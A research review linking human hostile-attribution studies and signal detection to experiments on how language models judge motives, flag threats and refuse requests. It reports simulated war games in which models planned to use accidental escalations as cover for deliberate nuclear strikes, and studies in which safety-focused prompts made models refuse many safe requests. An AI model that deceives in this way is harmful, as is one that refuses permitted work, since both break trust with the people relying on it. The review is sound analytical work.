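A fault at the first step can look the same from outside. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents* (Iselin, DeCoster and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence that begins with selective attention to negative cues. A child who noticed the laughter but missed the apology might reason sensibly from one-sided evidence. The fifth step, choosing a response, is roughly where a decision threshold would operate. Two children could agree that the bump was probably deliberate,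 but only one might think it likely enough to justify a shove.

A small experiment suggests that attention and interpretation jointly affect aggression. In *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, Puzzo, Hamid-Saifullah and colleagues (2026) had adults play a reaction game in which they chose how loud and how long a noise their supposed opponent would hear. People who interpreted ambiguity as hostile tended to report more aggression. Under strong provocation, the harshest noise came from people who both interpreted ambiguity as hostile and paid particular attention to angry faces. Only 53 people completed the game, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

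### How closely hostile attribution and aggression are linked

*Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) pooled 219 effect sizes for the link between hostile attribution and aggression, from 111 studies with 29,272 participants. The average effect was d = 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39). Here d is the difference between groups in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen aggressive child would show more hostile attribution than a randomly chosen other child about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The link is real, but it is far too weak to predict how any one child will behave.

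The link between hostile attribution and aggression also varies widely, with differences between studies accounting for 69 per cent of the variation in effect sizes. The average effect size was 0.27 in general samples, 0.48 among children referred to clinics, and 0.61 among aggressive children whose peers had rejected them. Whether the other child in the scene was a stranger, a classmate or an enemy made no reliable difference, which suggests a general tendency rather than a grudge against particular people.

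Verhoef and colleagues conclude that the link between hostile attribution and aggression grows stronger as the situation becomes more emotionally involving. Their best evidence is an effect of 1.33 when children dealt with a real peer, but it comes from two studies with 57 children in total. The other results fit the idea less well. Stories that children read for themselves gave a larger effect (0.44) than stories on video (0.23), though video would presumably be more involving.

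Most of these studies compare children at a single moment, so they don't show whether the hostile reading comes before the aggression. Dodge and colleagues followed 1,299 children for four years, starting when they were about eight. The children came from 12 groups in nine countries, including the Luo in Kenya, residents of two Italian cities, and three ethnic groups in one American city. In the third year, each child heard ten scenes like the one with the puddle, said whether the other child had acted by accident or on purpose, and picked a response.

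Children chose "on purpose" in 38.5 per cent of cases but said they would react aggressively in only 9.8 per cent. They predicted an aggressive reaction 19.6 per cent of the time when they thought the act was hostile and 3.7 per cent when they thought it was benign. Even children who thought the act was deliberate usually said they would not retaliate.

This fivefold difference appears to include differences between children, although the paper presents it as a comparison within each child. The two percentages combine to give exactly the overall 9.8 per cent, which suggests that they pool all the children's answers. The statistical model that compared answers within each child gave an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise a 3.7 per cent chance of aggression to only about 5.3 per cent.

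The evidence that hostile attribution predicts later aggression is also weaker than the paper's abstract implies. After Dodge and colleagues controlled for earlier aggression, hostile attribution predicted children's later ratings of their own aggression (a standardised effect of 0.18) but not their mothers' ratings of it (0.04, not significant). Earlier aggression also predicted later hostile attribution. An aggressive child may provoke real hostility and learn to expect it, so aggression and hostile attribution could each increase the other.

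In *Capturing mechanisms of change*, Alsem, Keulen and colleagues (2022) tested whether hostile attribution and aggression go together from week to week. In four weekly reports, 223 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 recorded more aggression in weeks when they also recorded more hostile intent (a standardised effect of 0.30). But the items asked how often people had been "mean to me" or had "wanted to bother me", so a child who really had been bullied that week would score high without any bias. The weekly hostile intent scores correlated only weakly, between 0.15 and 0.24, with the same children's answers to ambiguous scenes. The study therefore shows that children are more aggressive when they feel badly treated, but it is weaker evidence of whether they misjudge how others treat them.

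Hostile attribution can also be common and harmless. In *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, a study of Brazilian children, just over two thirds of the four-year-olds attributed hostile intent, and those who did were no more aggressive than the others at six or seven. Most children may grow out of it. The paper also suggests that a yes-or-no question about whether a character was mean may have drawn more accusations than an open question would have.

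### Whether a different interpretation changes behaviour

If hostile interpretations cause aggression, training people to interpret events more kindly should reduce aggression. *The effects of cognitive bias modification on hostile interpretation bias* (2024) combined 16 randomised studies of such training, with 1,449 participants. Hostile interpretations fell by a medium amount (d = −0.62) and aggression by a small amount (d = −0.28).

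Both results are weaker than they first appear. Interpretations changed significantly only on tests that resembled the training exercises, so people may have learned the exercise rather than a new way of interpreting others' behavior. Aggression fell significantly only when participants reported it themselves, and they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. On other measures of aggression, the effect was zero after the analysts removed one study with an exceptionally large result.

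Another team reviewed similar trials and concluded that the training works as a treatment. *One research question, two meta-analyses, three conclusions* (2024) attributes the disagreement partly to different definitions of the training and partly to how each study measured aggression. It concludes that the training is a good way to shift interpretations in an experiment but does not work as a treatment for aggression by itself. The central causal claim of the social information processing model remains plausible, but these trials do little to confirm it.

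### Screening for rare threats

We can't tell from these studies whether people raise too many alarms in security work, because the scenes have no correct answers. Baggage screening has correct answers, since a bag either contains a weapon or doesn't. Real threats are also very rare there, as they are on a computer network. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets well below 1 per cent in both airport checks and cancer screening.

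In laboratory visual searches, people miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials with a target from 50 to 1 per cent, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained airport screeners and radiologists show the same effect.

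*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that early studies generally found that both hits and false alarms fell as targets became rarer. This suggests that people missed more targets partly because they needed stronger evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion). They also said "nothing there" sooner.

Suppose that searchers who miss 7 per cent of targets also raise false alarms on 7 per cent of harmless bags, which makes sensitivity (d′) about 2.95 and the criterion (c) zero. If misses rise to 30 per cent while d′ stays the same, c must rise to 0.95 and false alarms must fall to about 0.8 per cent. When only one bag in 100 held a target, an ideal searcher who minded the two errors equally would miss 53 per cent of targets. At that base rate, missing 30 per cent would be the best policy for someone who thought a miss about six times as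 bad as a false alarm. On these assumptions, the searchers have adjusted sensibly to the base rate, but airports consider a missed bomb far more than six times as bad as an unnecessary bag search.

The criterion is only part of the explanation. Eye-tracking studies show that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so they never examine some of the weapons they miss. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that some errors come from motor habit, because people who keep pressing the "absent" button start to press it too soon.

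These misses are hard to prevent. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that improved the detection of rare targets was short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. False alarms rose as well. The bursts seem to make people more likely to report a target, much as a training set with too many threats makes a classifier more likely to flag one, though here the experimenters intended the effect.

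*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, however, frequency had the stronger effect. Telling people that a miss has serious consequences may therefore not fully offset their daily experience of seeing bags that are almost all harmless.

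### Deciding whether to shoot

Suspicion can also depend on who is being watched. For *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues built a video game in which Black and White men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. Players had to press "shoot" for armed men and "don't shoot" for the rest. They gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one.

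With these payoffs, failing to shoot an armed man scores 50 points less than shooting him, and shooting an unarmed man scores 25 points less than holding fire. Players should shoot whenever the chance of a gun exceeds one in three. This threshold and the share of men carrying guns were the same for both groups, so a player who aimed only for points would have had no reason to treat them differently.

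In a shooting game played under time pressure, players were more likely to shoot an unarmed man if he was Black and to spare an armed man if he was White. They distinguished guns from other objects about equally well for Black and White men, but set a lower criterion for Black men, meaning they needed less evidence of a gun before shooting. Their bias was related to how strongly they thought American culture portrays Black people as violent, but not to their own measured prejudice. Black and White players showed similar bias. The lower criterion could reflect a false belief that Black men were more likely to be armed, or a willingness to shoot them at a lower probability of a gun.

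In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues gave the game to police officers and members of the public. Both groups were slower when the correct answer went against the stereotype. The public again set a lower criterion for shooting Black men, but the officers did not, and they were also better at telling guns from other objects. Training may not explain this difference, since officers differ from the public in other ways, but a further experiment in which students practised the task also suggested that practice reduces the bias. The officers were less prone to this false alarm in the game, but the study does not establish how they behave on the street.

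### What carries over to machines

The method of showing people ambiguous scenes is easy to adapt to AI systems. An experimenter can show a system a login or message whose purpose is unclear, along with clearly hostile and clearly innocent versions, and ask how likely hostile intent is and, separately, what the system would do. Researchers have already asked language models to rate motives in this way. The lessons about scoring also apply, and the wording should not invite an accusation.

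Signal detection theory already applies to machines, and studies using the shooting game add a useful refinement by calculating the criterion separately for each group of people under suspicion. A detector with a reasonable average criterion could still flag some users on much less evidence than it needs to flag others.

The psychological explanations are harder to apply to AI agents. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that strong anger keeps children from reflecting, so they rely on hostile expectations, which they may have formed through harsh parenting or rejection by peers. A classifier trained on thousands of attacks has a skewed sample of events in its training data, but it has no history of being victimised. If a language model gives more hostile answers after an angry prompt, that shows how it responds to text but is not evidence that it feels provoked.

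One hostile answer does not show that a person or a model is generally suspicious. In Alsem and colleagues' study of children, 45.5 per cent of the variation in weekly scores was between weeks for the same child. A language model's answers may also change with its instructions or the wording of a scene, so an experimenter has to test for consistency before concluding that the model has a suspicious disposition.

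Human screeners also keep adjusting to how often they meet a threat. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold keeps applying the base rate built in by its training and threshold, however many harmless logins it processes. The drift towards misses among airport screeners is therefore no reason to expect the same drift in such a classifier.

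## Experiments on how language models judge motives and accidents

Language models and people can fill in the same questionnaire about motives, so researchers can compare their answers directly. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) does this with a story in which a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services that patients never received. Depending on the version, Bauer tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Each person or model then rates twelve statements about Bauer's reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

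The statements cover four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest, and a wish to harm or humiliate people. The last is closest to what questionnaires on hostile attribution measure. The human ratings came from two earlier studies by Brotzeller and colleagues. In one, 125 people read the story as if they had learned of it directly, and in the other, 742 people read it as if they had heard about it later.

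The main model was Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google with no special security training. It answered as 200 simulated respondents per version, matched to the human sample by age, gender and student status. When Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did. It rated his wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did in all four versions. When he reported the fraud, four Claude models from Anthropic and five models from an earlier study also rated him as less malicious than people did.

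This is the reverse of hostile attribution bias, at least compared with people. It doesn't show that the models were more accurate, since Bauer is fictional and has no true motive. Gemma's ratings also weren't always more favorable than people's. When Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including the two good ones.

### What the model suggests unprompted

People who rate a list of motives may agree with one they would not have thought of themselves. Wu and Shi therefore also used an open question that Brotzeller and colleagues had put to 201 people about Stephan, who works for an insurer and finds out that his colleagues have been misleading customers. In one version he tells nobody, and in the others he reports them. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people, depending on the version, wrote that Stephan wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues.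 Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times per version and gave such a motive in 0 to 1 per cent of its completions.

Adding one sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues raised the share to between 55 and 93 per cent. A sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair left it between 0 and 7 per cent, so the grudge itself caused the increase.

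Nobody tested the grudge version on people, so it is unclear whether 93 per cent is a sensible response to new information or an overreaction. Gemma's other free-text answers also changed for no good reason. When Stephan reported the matter internally, adding the armchair sentence raised the share of completions that named duty from 35 to 72 per cent. When he went to the regulator, the same sentence cut that share from 35 to 9 per cent. Almost no completions named malice, and that result was more stable.

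### Whether the model holds malice back

A model that gives a low rating for malice may have formed little suspicion, or it may have formed some and left it out of its answer, perhaps because its developers trained it to avoid accusing people. Wu and Shi used linear probes to distinguish these two cases. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates whether some property, in this case a motive, is present in a text from the numbers a model computes internally while processing it.

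They trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the stated motive for the act. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, he does it because he respects rules, is worried about the dog, wants the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument.

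Wu and Shi then took two readings at the point where Gemma was about to rate Bauer. One was the probe's output and the other was the rating itself, averaged over the probabilities that Gemma gave to the digits 1 to 6. They put both on a common scale:

index = (reading for Bauer − average for opposite-motive texts) / (average for same-motive texts − average for opposite-motive texts).

An index of 1 matches the level for texts that state the motive, and an index of 0 matches the level for texts that state its opposite. Here, the opposite of a wish to harm is duty. If Gemma were suppressing suspicion in its ratings, the internal index would be clearly higher than the rating index.

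When Bauer told the compliance office, the internal index for the wish to harm was 0.10 and the rating index was −0.02. When he told the authorities, they were 0.16 and 0.01. The difference between the two indexes was not statistically significant in either case. The probe could detect malice when the story contained it. A sentence stating that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt raised the internal index to between 0.90 and 1.01. A reason for resentment raised the internal index by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents the malice weakly and doesn't suppress it.

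By contrast, Gemma's ratings of Bauer's good motives were higher than the probes' internal readings in the same two versions. The differences were 0.49 and 0.61 for duty, and 0.74 and 0.67 for concern for others.

The conclusion about malice is less secure than the one about virtue. Both gaps are in the direction suppression would produce and are at least half as large as the effect of a grudge, so some suppression remains possible. The index also cannot detect a reluctance to attribute malice that applies equally to every text. If Gemma halved all its malice ratings, measured from the bottom of the scale, the numerator and denominator would both halve and the index would stay the same. In a preliminary check with one simulated respondent, the malice rating was only 2.06 out of 6 even when the story stated outright that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt. That could reflect such a reluctance, or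 just the wording of the items, which ask about harming or humiliating "others".

Wu and Shi also tested whether changing Gemma's internal state would change its ratings. They took the average difference between its internal states for texts about malice and for texts about duty, multiplied it by a strength α, and added it to the state just before the answer. At α = 0.88, the average rating for a wish to harm matched the human level. The rating for self-interest also rose almost to the human level, and the rating for concern for others, which was already too high, rose further. The internal state therefore influences the rating, but the added direction represents more than malice. No single adjustment reproduced the human pattern across all four motives.

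### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Language models look much less charitable in a simulated war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 matches. On each turn, both sides announced an intended move and then chose an actual one, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

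Payne added accidents to imitate technical failures and misunderstandings. When a side chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the program sometimes replaced the move with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The side that had the accident learned that it was unintended, but its opponent saw only the harsher move. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 matches (86 per cent).

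Payne presents the misreading of accidents as the clearest example of the fog of war. But Payne doesn't report in the main text how often opponents took an accident as deliberate, and most of the quotations about accidents there come from the side that had one. Claude, for example, wrote of its opponent that "they may interpret this as part of a calculated escalation strategy", and planned to use that as cover for a deliberate nuclear move. GPT-5.2 and Gemini also considered how to exploit their own accidents. These passages show models predicting that a rival will see intent in an accident, which is weaker evidence of misreading than a rival doing so.

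The two most destructive accidents can't settle the matter either, because each came on the last turn of a match and the opponent had no turn left to respond. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear move and the program turned it into all-out war.

In their explanations, the players sometimes attributed too much intent to a rival and sometimes too little. One player wrote that a rival's mismatched signals meant either deception or poor impulse control, and added "we should assume the former". GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to "poor self-calibration". Payne considers the habit deliberate, and GPT-5.2 lost that match.

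The instructions gave the players plenty of reason to suspect each other. One side's briefing described its opponent as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and the other's described its opponent as an imperialist power determined to keep its global dominance. In one scenario, both players read that they had credible evidence of a coming nuclear strike, possibly within hours. In another, the opponent was working to overthrow the player's government.

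Players also received a list of the opponent's last five announcements and moves. A second list recorded major "betrayals" (nuclear-level moves that went far beyond the announcement), which faded by only about 15 per cent a turn. The program compared the announcement with the final move, so a large enough accident would presumably have been listed as a betrayal. A player that then treated the accident as deliberate would have been following the label in its instructions.

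### Advisers and a sunken ship

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues had run with people. In one, a ship sinks and participants judge how likely it is that an adversary acted with hostile intent. People die in some versions of the scenario but not in others. Deaths are weak evidence of whether the sinking was deliberate, but human participants attributed more hostile intent when there were fatalities.

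GPT-4o showed the same effect when it simulated one person answering alone and when it simulated a leader deciding after hearing from advisers. In groups of equals, deaths made people more suspicious but had no reliable effect on the GPT-4o agents.

A transcript from one of these peer groups suggests why. The story contained the phrase "without further information", and all five agents took it as a reason for caution. They mentioned mechanical failure, asked for more intelligence and warned against escalation. At the end, most called hostile intent "somewhat unlikely" or "unlikely", and one declined to give a probability. Zhu and colleagues describe the group as representative, but a single transcript can't show how common these answers were.

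The simulated advisers also agreed with each other more than people did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of final answers within a peer group averaged 0.021 for GPT-4o and 0.037 for people. This comparison covers only 56 of 221 eligible pairs of groups, because in the others at least one agent gave no usable answer. If a security team asks several copies of one model for a second opinion, the copies may all base their answers on the same phrase.

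The missing effect of deaths does not mean that suspicion was low. A group that rated hostile intent as very likely whether or not anyone died would also show no effect.

### What might explain the contrast

The explanation with the best experimental support is a stated reason for malice, because Wu and Shi changed only that feature and included a control sentence. Gemma usually suggested malice when there was a grudge and almost never did otherwise. Payne's briefings gave reasons for malice throughout, while the ship story gave a reason for doubt. The same model could plausibly look paranoid in one setting and trusting in the other without any change in its general disposition.

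A history of escalation can also make suspicion reasonable. In Payne's matches, 60 per cent of Claude's most severe moves went beyond what it had announced. If about 10 per cent of those moves were accidents, only around one overshoot in six was accidental, and an opponent who assumed intent would usually have been right. GPT-5.2 overshot in only 9.9 per cent of all its moves, so an accident was a much more likely explanation when it did. An opponent with accurate beliefs would therefore have been more suspicious of Claude's overshoots than of GPT-5.2's, so comparing reactions to the two models' accidents would be a better test of bias than counting hostile interpretations.

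The adversarial role may matter too, but none of these experiments varied the role while keeping the evidence the same. Payne's rules also awarded territory to the side that escalated further, so a player could believe that a rival's move was probably an accident and still escalate to avoid losing territory.

GPT-5.2's response to deadlines illustrates the difference between judging an opponent's motives and deciding to act. On Payne's scale, where nuclear signalling begins at 125 points, its average move rose from 78 in open-ended matches to 200 in matches with a deadline. On the last turn of one match, its stated reason for using a nuclear weapon was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". This reason concerns the consequences of restraint, and it implies a lower threshold for acting but includes no new claim about the opponent's motives.

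Models also differ from each other. Payne compared each player's forecasts with the opponent's actual moves, so the forecasts, unlike the questionnaire answers, can be checked. On average, Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by 55 points, GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43, and Claude overestimated it by 6. These forecasts are of behaviour, not motive. The scale is also uneven, with steps of a few points at the bottom and 100 or more near the top, so a few mistakes about nuclear moves can dominate the average. The models also faced different opponents and a different mix of scenarios.

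The developer alone can't explain the contrast. Claude and Gemini models were among those that judged the whistleblower kindly, but Payne's Claude and Gemini players often escalated to nuclear weapons. The model versions differed, and so did nearly everything about the task. Even in the scenario that warned of an imminent nuclear strike, Claude began one match by pulling its forces back, noting that the intelligence had "significant gaps". Gemini, playing a different opponent in the same scenario, launched all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. GPT-4o, the only model in the ship-sinking groups, was among the more restrained models in an earlier foreign-policy benchmark, so other models might have been less cautious about the ship.

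### Discounting a source with something to gain

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trust a source less when it has a reason to mislead. In their first experiment, two copies of GPT-4o or of Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. The second copy then either received a number from the first as deliberate advice or secretly observed the first copy's answer, and could revise its own estimate.

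Both models moved further towards an observed answer than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it. But asking the models to reason step by step made them more trusting. In three of four cases, they moved more than 60 per cent of the way to the other player's number, compared with 34 to 37 per cent for people.

The second experiment used recommendations about money, property and medicine. Four characters, some closer to the listener than others, each recommended an option under four different incentives. Wu and colleagues compared the models' trust with a formula for how a speaker weighs the outcomes:

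joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward.

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for purely selfish to 1 for purely altruistic. A rational listener works backwards from a recommendation to the speaker's motives, and gives it less weight if a selfish speaker would have made it anyway. The judgements of models without extended reasoning correlated above 0.9 with human judgements and above 0.78 with those of the rational listener. Reasoning models had lower correlations, at 0.64 to 0.87 and 0.32 to 0.72 respectively.

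When models judged products from 300 real sponsored advertisements in YouTube videos, the correlation between their judgments and the rational listener's fell below 0.2, partly because other details in the adverts distracted them from the speaker's incentives. A prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives improved the results considerably. So although a grudge stated in one sentence had a clear effect, a clue to a motive may have a much weaker effect when it is in a long, messy log.

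These correlations measure how well a model distinguishes trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, not whether it is too suspicious overall. A model that distrusted every speaker by the same extra amount would have the same correlation. A reminder about motives could therefore improve the correlation while also making the model less trusting of honest speakers.

### The missing test of security training

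The main gap in these four studies is that none gives an intent questionnaire to the same model before and after security training. Training on attacks could teach a model that ambiguous behaviour is usually hostile, but the studies don't test this. If a model starts out more charitable than people, as Gemma did with the whistleblower, security training could make it more suspicious than it was but still no more suspicious than people are.

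Wu and Shi came closest by testing Gemma before its general training to follow instructions. Its internal signal for a wish to harm was no higher before this training than after it, so they found no sign that the training had removed suspicion. However, the earlier version's ratings were of little use because they differed by only about half a point between texts that stated a motive and texts that stated its opposite, compared with more than two points after training. Li and Zhao did compare models before and after a kind of security training, but they recorded refusals, which do not show how likely a model rates harmful intent to be.

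A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on security data and the other on an equal amount of unrelated material. The original and both copies would then estimate the probability of hostile intent in the same ambiguous and clear-cut logins before choosing what to do. Experienced analysts would judge the same logins.

If the security-trained copy rated ambiguous cases as more hostile than both the other copies and the analysts did, but still judged the clear cases correctly, that would be good evidence of hostile attribution. If it also misjudged the clear cases, the training would have damaged its ability to tell hostile acts from innocent ones. If its estimates of the probability of hostility stayed the same but it blocked more people, the training would have lowered its threshold for acting.

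The test should include cases unrelated to security, such as Tom telling the landlord about the dog. A model that became suspicious only of logins might have learned too high a base rate for attacks. If it also began to suspect Tom of wanting to get his neighbour into trouble, the training would have changed how it judges people more generally.

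## Experiments that separate telling threats apart from readiness to flag

Several experiments published in 2026 varied a model's instructions, version or internal activity and measured its ability to tell threats from harmless cases (d′) and its readiness to flag (c). In most of them, readiness to flag changed more clearly than d′.

### Instructions to be cautious

In their study of refusals, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 language models the same requests under different system prompts, which are standing instructions written by an operator and usually hidden from users. Each prompt had one of eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each priority came in three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level, making 72 prompts. The vaguest refusal prompts contained little more than "Be safety-first when responding",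 while the most detailed also covered what to do in doubtful cases.

The average criterion was 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models showed a drop. Discriminability (d′) changed less, averaging 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with the evidence prompts, for example, and the direction of the differences varied from model to model. It varied far more between models, from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten open models, which all answered the same 850 requests.

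If d′ stays at 2.4 while the criterion falls from 0.553 to 0.302, the model refuses about 82 per cent of unsafe requests instead of 74 per cent, and about 6.7 per cent of safe requests instead of 4.0 per cent. If one request in 100 is unsafe, the model refuses about 7 more unsafe requests and about 265 more safe ones per 10,000 requests. The change is worthwhile only if answering an unsafe request is at least 36 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Both criteria are above zero, so the average model leaned towards answering even with the refusal prompts.

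More detailed prompts had a similar effect. Averaged over all eight priorities, the criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with explicit ones that included a fallback rule. Discriminability did not differ significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). An operator who replaces a vague safety prompt with detailed rules may therefore get more refusals without better judgement.

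Refusal is only a proxy for judging a request to be a threat. A model may recognise a dangerous request and respond by offering a safe alternative or asking what the user intends, but the analysis counts both as failures to refuse. Prompts that stressed clarification raised the share of responses asking for it from 32.3 to 47.4 per cent. With those prompts, d′ was slightly lower (2.28), possibly because the models questioned some users they would otherwise have refused, rather than because they overlooked the danger. Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to threats, as when one response in the study declined to reproduce a long excerpt from a book.

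The labels add some noise. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified each response without seeing the request. One person checked 105 responses from the frontier models, and Llama's labels matched that person's on 68.6 per cent. Llama labelled 18 of the 21 responses that the person called refusals the same way. It also labelled six responses as refusals that the person considered safe help.

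The results for frontier models are the least certain. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests because of the cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on 28 requests that all 13 models had answered, and prompts still affected the criterion more than discriminability. But only eight of those requests were unsafe, which is too few to show how well a frontier model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones.

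*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on a task closer to security work, deciding whether to block or follow the links in 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1 per cent of the phishing emails when its prompt put security first and 97 per cent when its prompt put efficiency first. Those figures cover only misses, so they don't show how much of the change was in the model's ability to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones.

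Other prompts told the models what to look for, mainly whether the sender's address matched the domain of the link. In the best result, the model caught 93.7 per cent of phishing emails and blocked 3.8 per cent of legitimate ones (a d′ of about 3.3 and a criterion of about 0.12). If one email in 100 were phishing, about 80 per cent of the emails that such a filter blocked would be legitimate. The result also depends on the test set, in which 98.4 per cent of the legitimate emails had matching domains. When attackers used one domain of their own for both the sender's address and the link, the share of phishing emails that these prompts caught fell by up to half.

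### Successive models from one developer

Fukui (2026) argues in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, also changes how readily the model raises an alarm. The argument is based on a test in which models reviewed long documents for contradictions. In one contract, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. These contradictions are drafting errors rather than attacks, but d′ and c can be calculated in the same way.

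Fukui used four documents containing 16 contradictions, along with clean versions of the same documents. Five copies of a model each read part of a document without knowing that the others existed, and the system combined their reports. Each model reviewed the flawed documents 40 times and the clean ones 24 times. Each review had four checks, giving 160 checks for missed contradictions and 96 for false alarms.

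Dividing the documents made every capable model miss most of the contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 20.6 per cent when one copy read the whole document and 94.4 per cent when five copies each read part of it. With divided documents, Anthropic's systems raised 21 false alarms in 480 checks, and systems from five other developers raised 3 in 480. The table shows Anthropic's systems and the only other system that performed better than chance.

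| System | Contradictions found | False alarms in 96 checks | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.6% | 1 | 0.59 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 1 | 0.25 | 2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 4 | 0.12 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 13.8% | 6 | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 26.2% | 9 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9% | 0 | 0.55 | 2.29 |

Across the Anthropic systems, d′ is similar at the two ends but falls to 0.12 in between, and c rises before it falls, although Fukui describes d′ as roughly flat and c as falling steadily. All the d′ values are low, so none of these systems was good at telling flawed documents from clean ones.

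The rise in false alarms is probably not due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the totals because the four checks on each review are not independent. If each review is counted once, the first Anthropic system raised a false alarm in 1 of 24 reviews and the last in 6 of 24. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but the upward trend across all five systems is (p = 0.011).

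The design does not support the claim that alignment training caused the change. Fukui treats the five Anthropic systems as having had increasing amounts of alignment training, but doesn't measure how much any of them received. The last two are the same model with extended reasoning off and on, so their training is identical. False alarms still rose from 6 with reasoning off to 9 with it on, and the criterion fell from 1.29 to 0.96. These two systems produced 15 of the 21 false alarms. The other systems may differ in size, general ability and anything else that Anthropic changed between releases.

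The study cannot show that a falling criterion is unique to Anthropic, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only system from another developer with a meaningful criterion. GPT-5 scored below chance, and Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B found no contradictions in the divided documents and raised no false alarms. Any system that reports nothing gets a d′ of −0.17 and a criterion of 2.65 in this test, because the statistical correction for rates of zero depends on the number of checks.

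Even without the version of Opus 4.7 that used extended reasoning, Anthropic's systems raised 12 false alarms in 384 checks, about five times the rate of the other systems. They seem readier to report contradictions in this task. Fukui says the study has not isolated the training step responsible, and that the signal detection analysis was devised after the data came in. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Fukui identifies stronger alignment as the intervention that produces both the fewer misses and the extra false alarms.

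A better test compares a model with itself before and after training. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open models with their versions after post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. When they judged whether negated statements were true, it corrected errors that several of the original models had made. Post-training can therefore improve or damage discriminability depending on the task, so we cannot assume it changes only the criterion.

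Laubrock also told the models how common AI-written texts were. The original models adjusted their answers too little, and most of the post-trained models adjusted too much. If the same happened in security work, a post-trained model would become too suspicious when told that attacks are common and too trusting when told that they are rare.

### Adding a fear-related signal

Researchers can also change a model's readiness to flag without changing its instructions or training. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text. The model assessed photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes, 37 of which were unsafe. It called only ten buildings unsafe, all correctly, so its recall (the share of unsafe buildings it found) was 0.270 and its precision (the share of its "unsafe" calls that were correct) was 1.000.

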